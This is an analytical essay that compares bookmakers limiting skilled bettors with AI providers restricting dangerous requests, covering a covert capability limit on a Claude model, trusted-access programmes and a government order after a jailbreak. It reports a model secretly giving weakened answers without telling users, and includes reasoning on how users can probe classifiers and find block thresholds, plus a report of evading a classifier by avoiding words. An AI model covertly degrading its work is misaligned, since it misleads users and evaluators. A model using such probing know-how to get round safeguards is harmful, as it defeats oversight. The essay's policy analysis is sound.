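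A provider can often avoid this choice by refusing the dangerous request and leaving the account open. It learns what the user wanted without supplying it, much as a bookmaker can learn from a $50 bet even if it accepts only a small part of it. This works only while the user keeps asking the same provider. The ChatGPT user who wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi returned to the same account after a refusal, but the biology platform redirected its requests to other companies' models.

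Fallback to a weaker model gives the user a reason to stay. Anthropic describes a researcher working on bird flu who exchanged thousands of messages with its weakest models over several weeks, because classifiers blocked the most dangerous parts of such work on stronger ones. Anthropic thinks the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and planning, while it learned a good deal about the research before banning the account. Fallback is safe only if the weaker model can't contribute much, and providers will have to keep checking that as they replace older models with better ones.

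## Secret limits and announced limits

Customers who don't know about a limit have no reason to hide from it. A company copying an AI model may keep using an account that quietly gives it weaker answers. If banned, it could switch to a new account within days. Secrecy also makes it harder to work out what triggers the limit. But harmless customers who don't know about a limit can't report a mistake or switch to another firm, and they may be paying for something they aren't getting. Announcing the limit helps these customers but also warns the people the firm is worried about.

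In 2026, Massachusetts began requiring bookmakers to explain their limits, and Anthropic released a model with a hidden limit that it agreed to make visible within 48 hours.

### The Massachusetts notice rule

At the end of 2025, bookmakers in every American state could limit a customer without notice, according to *Massachusetts To Require Operators To Inform Patrons If, Why They Are Limited* (Dorson, 2025). That December, after the study that linked stake factors to closing-line value, staff at the Massachusetts regulator offered the commissioners two versions of a rule. Option A required bookmakers to tell customers that their betting had been limited. Option B also required "a specific explanation" and a list of the markets affected. Most commissioners preferred Option B, and its wording appears in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Revised Notice of Public Hearing* (2026). Neither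 option restricted which customers bookmakers could limit or by how much.

The commission unanimously adopted the rule on 26 February 2026. The rule requires "timely notice", which the commissioners took to mean within 48 hours. Edelstein (2026), in *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You’ll Now Know Why*, reports that they also agreed to require a separate notice and explanation each time a bookmaker cuts a customer's maximum, for example from $75 to $50 and later to $25. Bookmakers must also notify customers they limited before the rule took effect on 1 June, even years earlier, and those whose limits carried over from another state. They must keep all the notices for the regulator to audit.

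One operator had suggested telling customers that a limit was "due to a business decision". Commissioner Paul Brodeur called this "kind of offensive", and staff confirmed that such a phrase would break the rule.

### The first notices

Bettors began posting their notices online on 1 June. *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They're Limited* (Edelstein, 2026) quotes two DraftKings notices, which gave different reasons but contained the same error, "indicative of indicative of", so DraftKings evidently used a template. A template doesn't necessarily break the rule, because the same reason can apply to many customers who bet in the same way. But Gaming Intelligence describes the required reason as "individualized", and a template makes it hard to tell whether anyone looked at the customer's account.

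The table also draws on Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* and Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*.

| Bookmaker | Reason given | What a puzzled customer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| DraftKings | "targeting perceived market inefficiency" | Very little, since any bet at generous odds might qualify |
| DraftKings | "attempting to exploit potential latency associated with live market updates" | The problem is bets placed during matches |
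| Fanatics | "a network of restricted users that signal potential arbitrage positions" | Fanatics connects the account with other people's |
| FanDuel | "pricing inefficiencies and/or market timing" | The problem is the odds, the timing or both |
| BetMGM | "low-volume or unusual markets" | Betting on bigger events might help |

Bettors complained that the reasons were vague. Legal Sports Report points out that the notices it saw named a general kind of behaviour without identifying the bets behind the limit. A customer who gets the second DraftKings notice can't check whether the company means one lucky bet or 50 suspicious ones. The vaguest reason went to a bettor who calls himself TheArbFather online and presumably already knew why DraftKings had limited him. An ordinary customer would have much more trouble understanding the same notice.

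### Closed accounts and missing notices

Parameter, a website that covered the rule, reports that some bookmakers have closed accounts instead of sending limit notices, and Blockport also mentions closures. It is unclear how common this is or how many of those accounts the bookmakers would have closed anyway. British operators, which were under no such rule, closed about half of the accounts they restricted. But if bookmakers can avoid explaining a limit by closing the account, the rule may leave some customers worse off.

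The first figures on compliance appeared in November. Mullan (2026), in *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses*, reports a staff memo alleging that Fanatics failed to notify 132 customers it had limited between 29 July and 7 September. If it limited all of them during those 41 days, that is about three a day in Massachusetts. The regulator had announced no penalty, and its papers included no explanation from Fanatics.

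The same papers describe a case of proxy betting unrelated to stake limits. Bill Simmons, a media personality, said on his podcast that an acquaintance in Massachusetts had placed bets for him through his FanDuel account. FanDuel counted 22 bets worth $21,800. Simmons apparently used a proxy because the law requires bettors to be physically in the state.

Nobody has yet published evidence on whether the notices lead more bettors to disguise themselves. Arizona Sports Fans' *Massachusetts bettors could soon have wagering limitations explained* reports that when the commission advanced the rule, its chair, Jordan Maynard, expected data in 2026 on whether it had "moved the needle in a positive direction". Fanatics could help answer the question by comparing the 132 customers affected by its lapse with those it notified shortly before and afterwards, to see which group was quicker to change its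 betting or to share a device with a new account. The groups would be small, and the comparison would mislead if the lapse affected one type of customer more than others.

### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. On page 13, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker help with building frontier models. It would answer these requests itself, without telling the user that Anthropic had limited its effectiveness, whereas requests about biology or hacking would trigger a visible fallback.

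Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original. It named three possible methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text of the request before the model reads it.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that, when added to the model's internal calculations, push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which the provider can then apply to particular requests.

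Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on a particular customer could still be large. If the affected organisations sent as many requests as the average customer, Anthropic would be weakening roughly 30% of their answers (0.03/0.1). The true share is probably lower, because organisations that build AI models are likely to be heavy users.

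Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, explains that the company restricts this work because it fears speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worries about most are also the most likely to ignore those terms. The revised card also reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. Anthropic treated these failures mainly as a question of the model's welfare, but they also suggest that it is difficult to weaken a model without causing obvious symptoms.

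### The objections and the reversal

Critics responded within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned". He said he could not trust it for his own research and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for biology. Understanding AI reports that other critics feared the secrecy would hamper academic research.

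Some critics objected to the limit itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the case that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Announcing the limit does little to address Howard's and Neyshabur's objections, and only partly addresses Ball's.

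Anthropic apologised and changed the safeguard to a visible fallback. Software that uses the API now gets a refusal with a reason and a machine-readable category. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it had chosen secrecy because users can probe a visible safeguard, which therefore takes longer to make robust. The company said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner. It now called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests while the company improved it.

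Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop restricting this kind of work altogether. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly, though he thought it had not fully restored trust.

### How much secrecy protects a safeguard

Anthropic's argument about probing is sound in principle. Mowshowitz calls a visible flag an "oracle" because it tells people whether each request has triggered the classifier. If a classifier scored every request from 0 to 1,023 and blocked those above a secret cut-off, someone who could produce a request with any score would find the cut-off in ten attempts by halving the remaining range each time (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Real users can't choose their scores so precisely, but they still learn something from each block.

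With a hidden limit, they have to judge from the quality of the answers, which varies anyway. If the model normally succeeds at a task 80% of the time and the limit reduces this to 60%, the number of attempts needed to see the difference at two standard errors is

n = 4 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² = 40

The user needs 40 attempts at an unrestricted task for comparison and another 40 for each point tested. Finding the cut-off would therefore take about 440 attempts instead of ten, and the user would probably draw the wrong conclusion at some of those points.

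The protection is weaker when the limit is severe. If the limit cuts the success rate from 80% to 20%, about four attempts at each point are enough to notice the drop. A provider that wants to hold back a determined rival therefore has to weaken the answers so much that the limit becomes easier to find. A mild limit may stay hidden, but it leaves the rival with most of the help.

A large laboratory can run 440 attempts automatically if the task is easy to grade. A graduate student asking for help with one experiment is unlikely to repeat the request even four times, so the hidden limit could mislead the student for longer than the laboratory it was meant for. This is less of a concern for work such as chip design, where even a laboratory may need days to tell a good answer from a mediocre one.

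Anthropic disclosed in the system card that it was weakening its answers to some requests, but not which ones, so everyone who worked on AI models had a reason to doubt the answers they got. This is Mowshowitz's main argument against the hidden version. If customers came to suspect 3% of their requests when Anthropic was weakening 0.03%, at most one suspicion in 100 would be correct, but customers would still have to deal with the false ones. If Anthropic had not disclosed the policy at all, customers would have had no such doubts until somebody found out, but the reaction would presumably have been worse.

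Mowshowitz concludes that a visible limit would be less disruptive even if it affected ten times as many requests. For honest users, that is true if a secretly weakened answer harms them, on average, more than ten times as much as a visible fallback. This seems likely, since a fallback means losing a few minutes or getting a somewhat worse answer, while bad training code that looks correct can waste days. The comparison leaves out what rivals gain from being able to probe the safeguard. For a limit on help with pathogens, the gain from probing could outweigh a lot of inconvenience, yet Anthropic made its biology safeguards visible from the start.

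Mowshowitz also defends Anthropic by pointing out that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, because training makes models less willing or able to produce them. But those effects are part of the model everyone uses, so ordinary tests include them. The hidden limit on Fable 5 depended on the request, so a customer could test the model on one subject, find it excellent, and get worse work on another without knowing why.

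### Noticing a limit without a notice

Bookmakers can hardly hide a stake limit from someone who wants to bet more than it allows. A customer who asks to stake $500 and is offered $5 immediately learns that there is a limit and how large it is. The Massachusetts notice adds a reason and a list of markets. A customer who normally bets $5 may learn of the limit only from the notice, but the limit makes little difference to them. A sharp bettor will run into the limit at the next attempt, so they don't need the notice to warn them to start hiding.

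A restriction that reduces the odds is easier to miss because the bet still goes through, but the customer can compare the odds with those another person sees. Users who get a weakened AI answer have no public standard to compare it with. They would have to know what the full-strength model would have written, and people often ask a model because they don't know the answer.

Secretly weakening a model can also distort research about it. For example, a test might have 100 programming tasks, 30 of which involve training AI systems, and the model might normally pass 60% of each kind. If a hidden limit halves its success rate on those 30, it passes 9 of them and 42 of the others, for a score of 51%. An evaluator would report that the model is less capable than it is. Someone studying whether AI can speed up AI research, one of the risks Anthropic cites for the safeguard, would underestimate the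 model's ability to do so.

Evaluators can account for fallbacks they can see. Vals AI knew which questions Fable 5 had refused, so it could score the model both with and without Opus 4.8's answers to them. If the limit had been hidden, Vals AI could have published only the combined result and could not have known that part of it came from a deliberately weakened model. Evaluators would avoid this problem if the provider gave them an unrestricted version, but most researchers buy the same access as everyone else.

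### How specific a reason can be

A firm can safely disclose its reason for a restriction if customers can avoid the restriction only by giving up the behaviour the firm objects to. A bettor who learns that he was limited for late bets on live matches can escape the limit by no longer betting on outdated odds, which is what DraftKings wants. BetMGM's reason works similarly, because a customer who moves to bigger markets faces odds that are harder to beat. A bookmaker could even tell customers that they beat the closing line too often, because lowering their average by priming the account with bad bets would cost them money.

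Fanatics' reason is riskier to disclose, because a syndicate would learn that the bookmaker has connected its accounts and may be able to make them look less alike without betting any worse. But it is also the reason an innocent customer most needs to hear, because the only connection may be a brother who bets from the same house. Fanatics could tell the customer that it suspects a link to another account and invite an explanation, without revealing whether it relied on a device, an address or the timing of bets.

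AI providers can usually disclose the subject category of a restricted request safely. A person who asked about training infrastructure learns almost nothing from the category "frontier AI development". The category is most useful to people whose requests were misclassified. For example, a doctor whose question about hospital software is marked as cybersecurity learns why it was restricted and can report the mistake.

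More detail soon becomes dangerous, because AI users can often reword a request without changing its purpose. Mowshowitz quotes researchers who said, perhaps in jest, that they got their work past the classifier by avoiding certain words. This would be easier if the provider marked the sentence that triggered a block, and easier still with a numerical score, which would show users whether each change brought them closer to the cut-off. It would be safer to tell users only whether the trigger was in their own message, an attached file or a search result. That would help someone who was blocked because of text they had never read, though it would also give an attacker a little guidance.

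How often users get feedback also matters. A Massachusetts bookmaker explains each cut to a bettor's limit once and has up to 48 hours to do so. An AI user can learn within seconds whether a request has been flagged, then try again hundreds of times in a day. AI providers therefore have reason to give less detail about a single request than a bookmaker gives about an account. They can be more forthcoming when they suspend an account, because that happens rarely and the user has more at stake. They can also look for probing, since honest customers rarely send a long series of blocked requests that differ by only a few words.

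Some explanations may be too revealing for customers but still suitable for a regulator. Massachusetts bookmakers had until 3 November 2026 to answer the regulator's survey on their use of AI, according to *Massachusetts Sets AI Disclosure Deadline For Sportsbooks* (2026). The regulator can compare those answers with the notices customers receive and check whether the stated reasons are the real ones, which a customer who gets a vague letter can't do.

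## Verified access and other alternatives to restriction

A bookmaker can accept skilled customers and still make money if it learns from their bets or if other customers' losses cover their winnings. Some betting firms have worked this way for decades. Since early 2026, AI providers have tried trusted access, which loosens safeguards for verified users and so gives experts a reason to identify themselves.

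### Bookmakers that welcome winners

The online bookmaker Pinnacle and the Las Vegas bookmaker Circa both advertise that they take bets from winners. Pinnacle's margin on a big event is often only 2% to 3%, and it relies on a high volume of bets. Bookmakers like these respond to a skilled bettor's bet by changing their odds instead of the bettor's limit.

Suppose a bookmaker opens a tennis match at odds of 1.96 on each player, a 2% margin, and accepts at most $1,000 a bet. One player's true chance of winning is 52%. A sharp bettor stakes $1,000 on her, which costs the bookmaker $19 on average (0.52 × 1.96 − 1 = 0.019). The bookmaker then cuts her odds to 1.88, at which it again earns about 2% on bets on her, and raises the maximum. The low opening maximum lets it correct its price at an average cost of $19, whereas taking $50,000 of informed money at the old odds would have cost it $960 on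 average.

Because everyone has the same maximum bet, sharp bettors have no reason to pose as losing bettors. They may still want several accounts, since ten people who each bet $1,000 at the same moment can bet $10,000 in total before the odds move.

Retail bookmakers could survive sharp bettors too, but they restrict them because they earn more without them. A bookmaker with a 5% margin on other bettors' money breaks even, before other costs, if bettors with a 3% edge place 62.5% of all the money bet, and it makes a profit if they place less.

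### Exchanges and prediction markets

A betting exchange avoids the problem by never taking a side in a bet. Whelan (2025), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, explains how Betfair, the largest exchange, matches customers who disagree. For example, one customer might bet £1 on Italy to beat Germany at soccer, at odds of 4.3, while another puts up the £3.30 that the first stands to win. Betfair holds the £4.30 and pays it to the winner, typically minus 2% of the winnings.

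If Italy's true chance is 24%, the backer expects to gain 3.2p before commission (0.24 × 4.3 − 1 = 0.032) and the other customer expects to lose the same amount. Betfair charges commission to whichever customer wins, and it averages about 3.1p. The average would be almost the same if Italy's chance were 23% and the backer were expected to lose money. Betfair therefore has little reason to care which customer is skilled, although the backer's share of the commission takes about half of the backer's edge.

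On an exchange, skilled bettors win money from other customers rather than from the operator. Whelan distinguishes makers, who post odds and wait for someone to accept them, from takers, who accept the odds on offer. In the Germany match, takers who backed a team could expect to lose about 0.7% before commission. Across more than 200,000 soccer matches between 2022 and 2024, takers who bet before kick-off or early in the match lost most heavily on outsiders, while makers came close to breaking even on most bets. A huge amount of Betfair's trading comes from software connected directly to the exchange, the kind of betting that retail bookmakers try to detect and limit.

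A betting exchange doesn't set personal stake limits, but customers can bet only as much as others will accept. For example, only £135 was available on Italy at odds of 4.3, and anyone who wanted to stake more had to take 4.2. Specialists in obscure events may find almost nobody to bet against.

Betfair charges its largest winners extra. For years its premium charge took up to 60% of a very successful customer's profit. In January 2025 Betfair replaced it with an "expert fee" of 20% for customers who had won more than £25,000 over a year and 40% for those above £100,000. A bettor with a 3% edge who pays 40% of the profit keeps a 1.8% edge, so betting openly is still worthwhile. Borrowing an account can cost more. Billy Walters gave up half his profit to bet through Phil Mickelson. But the thresholds also give winners a reason to hide, because they can avoid the expert fee on £200,000 of winnings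 by splitting it evenly across ten accounts.

Prediction markets such as Kalshi work similarly. Customers trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Whelan cites a model of Kalshi in which informed traders post offers and uninformed traders accept them. The consultant Dustin Gouker told the Massachusetts regulator that letting in exchanges, prediction markets and bookmakers that accept sharp bettors was the "best solution to the issue of limiting" (Dorson, 2025, *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited*).

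That would help sharp bettors more than recreational ones. Prediction markets answer to a federal regulator and don't have to follow the state's consumer protections, which are among the strictest in the country. The state's attorney general sued Kalshi over this in September 2025. Recreational bettors who moved to these markets would have less protection while trading against better-informed people.

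### A guaranteed minimum bet

Australian racing authorities have limited how far bookmakers can cut a customer's stakes. In 2014 Racing NSW, which runs thoroughbred racing in New South Wales, began requiring larger bookmakers to accept fixed-odds bets up to a set size from any customer. Victoria followed in 2016. Under the New South Wales rule, bookmakers had to accept bets on which they stood to lose up to A$2,000 at city meetings and A$1,000 elsewhere. At a city meeting, a customer could stake A$500 at odds of 5 but only A$100 at odds of 21. Bookmakers could not get around the rule by closing a customer's account, which some bookmakers in Massachusetts reportedly did to avoid sending limit notices.

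Evidence of the effects is thin. Bookmakers still take bets on these races, so they can evidently bear the cost, but they may have widened their margins to cover it. The increase they would need depends on the share of stakes placed by skilled bettors. If bettors with a 3% edge placed 2% of all stakes, the bookmaker could recover their winnings by taking about 0.06 cents more from each recreational dollar. If they placed 20%, it would have to take 0.75 cents more.

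Gouker expects American operators to respond to a ban on limits with fewer markets, worse odds and fewer promotions. He pointed to Illinois, where some bookmakers added surcharges or minimum stakes in response to a tax on each wager, though he acknowledged the comparison isn't exact. A guaranteed minimum would be milder than a ban, because the bookmaker could still refuse the very large bets that cost it most.

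### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

An AI provider cannot solve its main problem by adjusting a price, so trusted access tries to establish the user's purpose. When OpenAI announced a pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026), it admitted that restrictions have "historically created friction for good-faith work".

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how approving users reduces refusals. When a user asked for a demonstration of a published software flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and suggested safer alternatives. For an approved user, the same model wrote the demonstration but declined to try it on a live website. The specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared to do so and tested the attack on a practice server. OpenAI had trained the specialised model mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to be much more capable.

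OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and Red is for advanced security assessments that the owner of the system has authorised. OpenAI lists what each tier unlocks:

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
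| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red. They must be at least 18, pay for a plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key that nobody can copy. Organisations describe their security work and the account they will use. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which gives it a good deal of discretion.

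Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval, and approved users still encounter some blocks, even with Red. They may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell access or pass it on to customers. They are also still subject to data retention.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published in October, says that the safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work". Verified professionals can apply for one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out in detail:

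| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Testing power grids or flight systems |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

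All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and states that it meets certain security standards. Red Team applicants must provide more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability, and an in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications with the US government.

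Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse, but organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this for internal work. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Approval covers only a firm's own systems by default, so a company that tests its clients' systems needs a second approval, which takes about a week.

For biology, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organisations access to the company's most capable models for internal research. The programme had only just enrolled its first participants in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers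 their biosafety and security controls before granting access.

Neither company appears to publish how many people these programmes have admitted or rejected. The available figures concern Project Glasswing, which gives Anthropic's Mythos models to organisations that protect critical software. VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reports that one expansion added 150 organisations. Without rejection figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a programme screens applicants carefully or approves nearly everyone who can prove their identity.

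### When verification fails

OpenAI has acknowledged that a technical problem in its verification process affected some individual Blue accounts, and it removed their access when it corrected the problem. It apologised and told the account holders to apply again, without promising to approve them. It didn't disclose how many people were affected or whether the problem had let in anyone who should have been rejected.

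A thread on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, describes the opposite mistake. A self-described security researcher at a large company passed the identity check, run by the firm Persona, but OpenAI still refused access. Support staff said that they could not override or explain the result, and that the process allowed no retries or appeals. The researcher said that Anthropic had approved a similar application instantly, and that a teammate got into OpenAI's programme after several attempts on different devices.

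This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it didn't disclose. OpenAI now lets some applicants try again, but support staff still can't override a refusal. Anthropic allows rejected applicants to reapply after seven days. A restricted bettor in Massachusetts gets a reason for the limit, however vague, while an expert rejected by OpenAI may get none.

### Whether it pays to come forward

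Sharp bettors hide their skill because bookmakers lower the limits of bettors who show it. Trusted access reverses that incentive, since a security certificate or a record of discovered vulnerabilities can help an expert get access to more of the model's capabilities. This gives honest experts a reason not to split their work between accounts or disguise their questions.

The provider gains too, even if verification never catches an attacker. Suppose its classifiers flag 10,000 users a week, of whom 9,000 are security professionals, 990 are other harmless people and 10 are attackers, or one in 1,000. If 8,000 of the professionals become verified, only 2,000 flagged users remain unverified, and one in 200 of them is an attacker. The provider can then investigate each one more thoroughly. If two attackers also get verified, about one in 250 of the remaining users is still an attacker, but the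 two verified attackers now face weaker safeguards.

How much an expert gains depends on the tier. A freelance researcher with Daybreak Blue has provided an ID and bought a security key, yet gets the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone who did neither. Anthropic's offer to individuals is better because the lowest tier includes its Mythos models. For some testers, data retention may be a bigger problem than blocked requests, particularly if their clients don't allow outsiders to keep information about weaknesses in the clients' systems.

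Price, at least, is not the obstacle, since Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens, less than the $10 Fable 5 cost at launch.

### Accounts worth borrowing

A verified account is also valuable to people who couldn't get one honestly. When Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation in February 2026, it said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it called the routes "most commonly exploited for setting up fraudulent accounts". These routes presumably gave newcomers some benefit for claiming to belong to a favoured group, and people who didn't belong made the same claim.

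Suppose 1,000 people apply for verified access and 10 of them are attackers. If the checks reject 90% of the attackers and 5% of the others, the provider admits about 940 honest users and one attacker. That is far better than weakening the safeguards for all 1,000. But if verified access makes an attacker ten times as dangerous, the one who gets in could do as much harm as all ten would have done without it. The programme can still be worthwhile because of what the honest users do with their access, but a provider that counts only the share of attackers it rejects will overestimate how safe the programme is.

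The providers' security rules make verified accounts harder to steal. Anthropic requires participants to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting them even in the lowest tier. The hackers who used a company's stolen key for three weeks would have lost access within a week under the seven-day rule, unless they also stole its replacement. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses the customer has registered.

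These measures do less against a professional who lends an account willingly. The owner of a physical key can plug it in for someone else, just as a proxy bettor can log in for a friend. But a penetration tester whose ID is on file risks a career and possibly prosecution, while a proxy bettor risks losing a betting account. Account lending should therefore be rarer than in betting, though people may pay much more for an account that can help them attack a bank.

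### Experts without an institution

Verification is easiest for people whose employers can vouch for them. Both companies keep individuals out of their higher cybersecurity tiers, and both biology programmes require an organisation. At Anthropic, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or public credit must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide evidence of recent client work. A skilled tester who works alone can't meet those conditions.

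Independent bug bounty researchers can get Anthropic's Defense tier, which covers checking whether a vulnerability is real. Developing an exploit falls under the Red Team tier, though a software company may want to see one before it pays. OpenAI's individual programme is not available in every region. Its users lose approval if they no longer have a qualifying security key, and may have to repeat the identity check to regain approval.

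The providers have a reason to favour institutions, since a firm can supervise its staff and has more assets at risk. But institutional backing is a poor measure of trustworthiness, because a dishonest employee may have it when an honest freelancer doesn't. Verification was supposed to remove the motive to hide, but the freelancer still has that motive and can avoid the checks altogether by using an open-weight model.

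One alternative gives people the results of a model's work without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of weaknesses with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask it to write an attack. This reduces the need to judge each user's intentions, but attackers can also use a list of weaknesses. The service is meant for code the customer owns, which is hard to enforce when anyone can copy an open-source program. It launched only for business customers, although Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

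### The order against foreign nationals

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that a US export-control order on 12 June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The company had released both models three days earlier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

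Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the order didn't tell it to cut off Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* notes that the company had updated its privacy policy earlier that month to let it ask some users for a driver's licence or passport. Those checks were unlikely to satisfy the order, since most American driver's licences don't show citizenship.

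Checking the account holder would not have been enough either. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. It points out that people can reach a model through a sales platform or programming tool their employer has connected to it. An American company could be the verified customer while its foreign staff sent the requests. Even a check that misjudged one user in 1,000 would make 100,000 mistakes among 100 million users.

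The government was concerned about a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It argued that such a narrow finding shouldn't lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. This is mostly Anthropic's version of events, because the letter it received gave no details of the security concern.

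Nationality was a poor proxy for that danger. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, while the order shut out foreign defenders who had never tried it. In the eventual solution, which involved no nationality checks, Anthropic introduced a stricter cybersecurity classifier at the end of June that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the company promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

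Some organisations regained access before the public did. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the group as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Verification worked for that short list of known organisations but could not be extended quickly to the general public.

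### Which betting remedies carry over

Charging for use works for AI customers whose only problem is that they cost the provider too much. A subscriber who exceeds a flat-price allowance can buy more, much as a successful Betfair customer can pay the expert fee and keep betting. A provider could also sell rivals a licence to train on its model's answers. The fee might compensate the provider for helping a competitor, but it would not resolve the concern that the competitor will release a dangerous model without safeguards.

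No such price exists for access that could lead to serious harm to other people. If one customer in 10,000 would use a model to cause $100 million of damage, the provider would have to charge each customer $10,000 to cover the expected loss. The money would also go to the provider instead of the victims. Compulsory insurance could compensate the victims, but it could not undo deaths from a pathogen.

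The exchange model fails for a related reason. A hospital that loses its records to a hacker never agreed to the risk, whereas someone who bets against Italy on Betfair chooses the odds and the stake, and can stop betting after a few losses to better-informed customers.

A more useful counterpart to Australia's guaranteed minimum may be a provider's promise to give every customer, verified or not, at least the help that is already freely available from open-weight models. This would add fairly little danger, although a commercial service may be easier to use than a downloaded model. It would also let the provider see requests that now go elsewhere, and independent researchers could rely on the guaranteed help while they wait for approval. The minimum would rise as open-weight models improved, and providers would have to decide what to do if those models became capable of something that no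 responsible company should offer.
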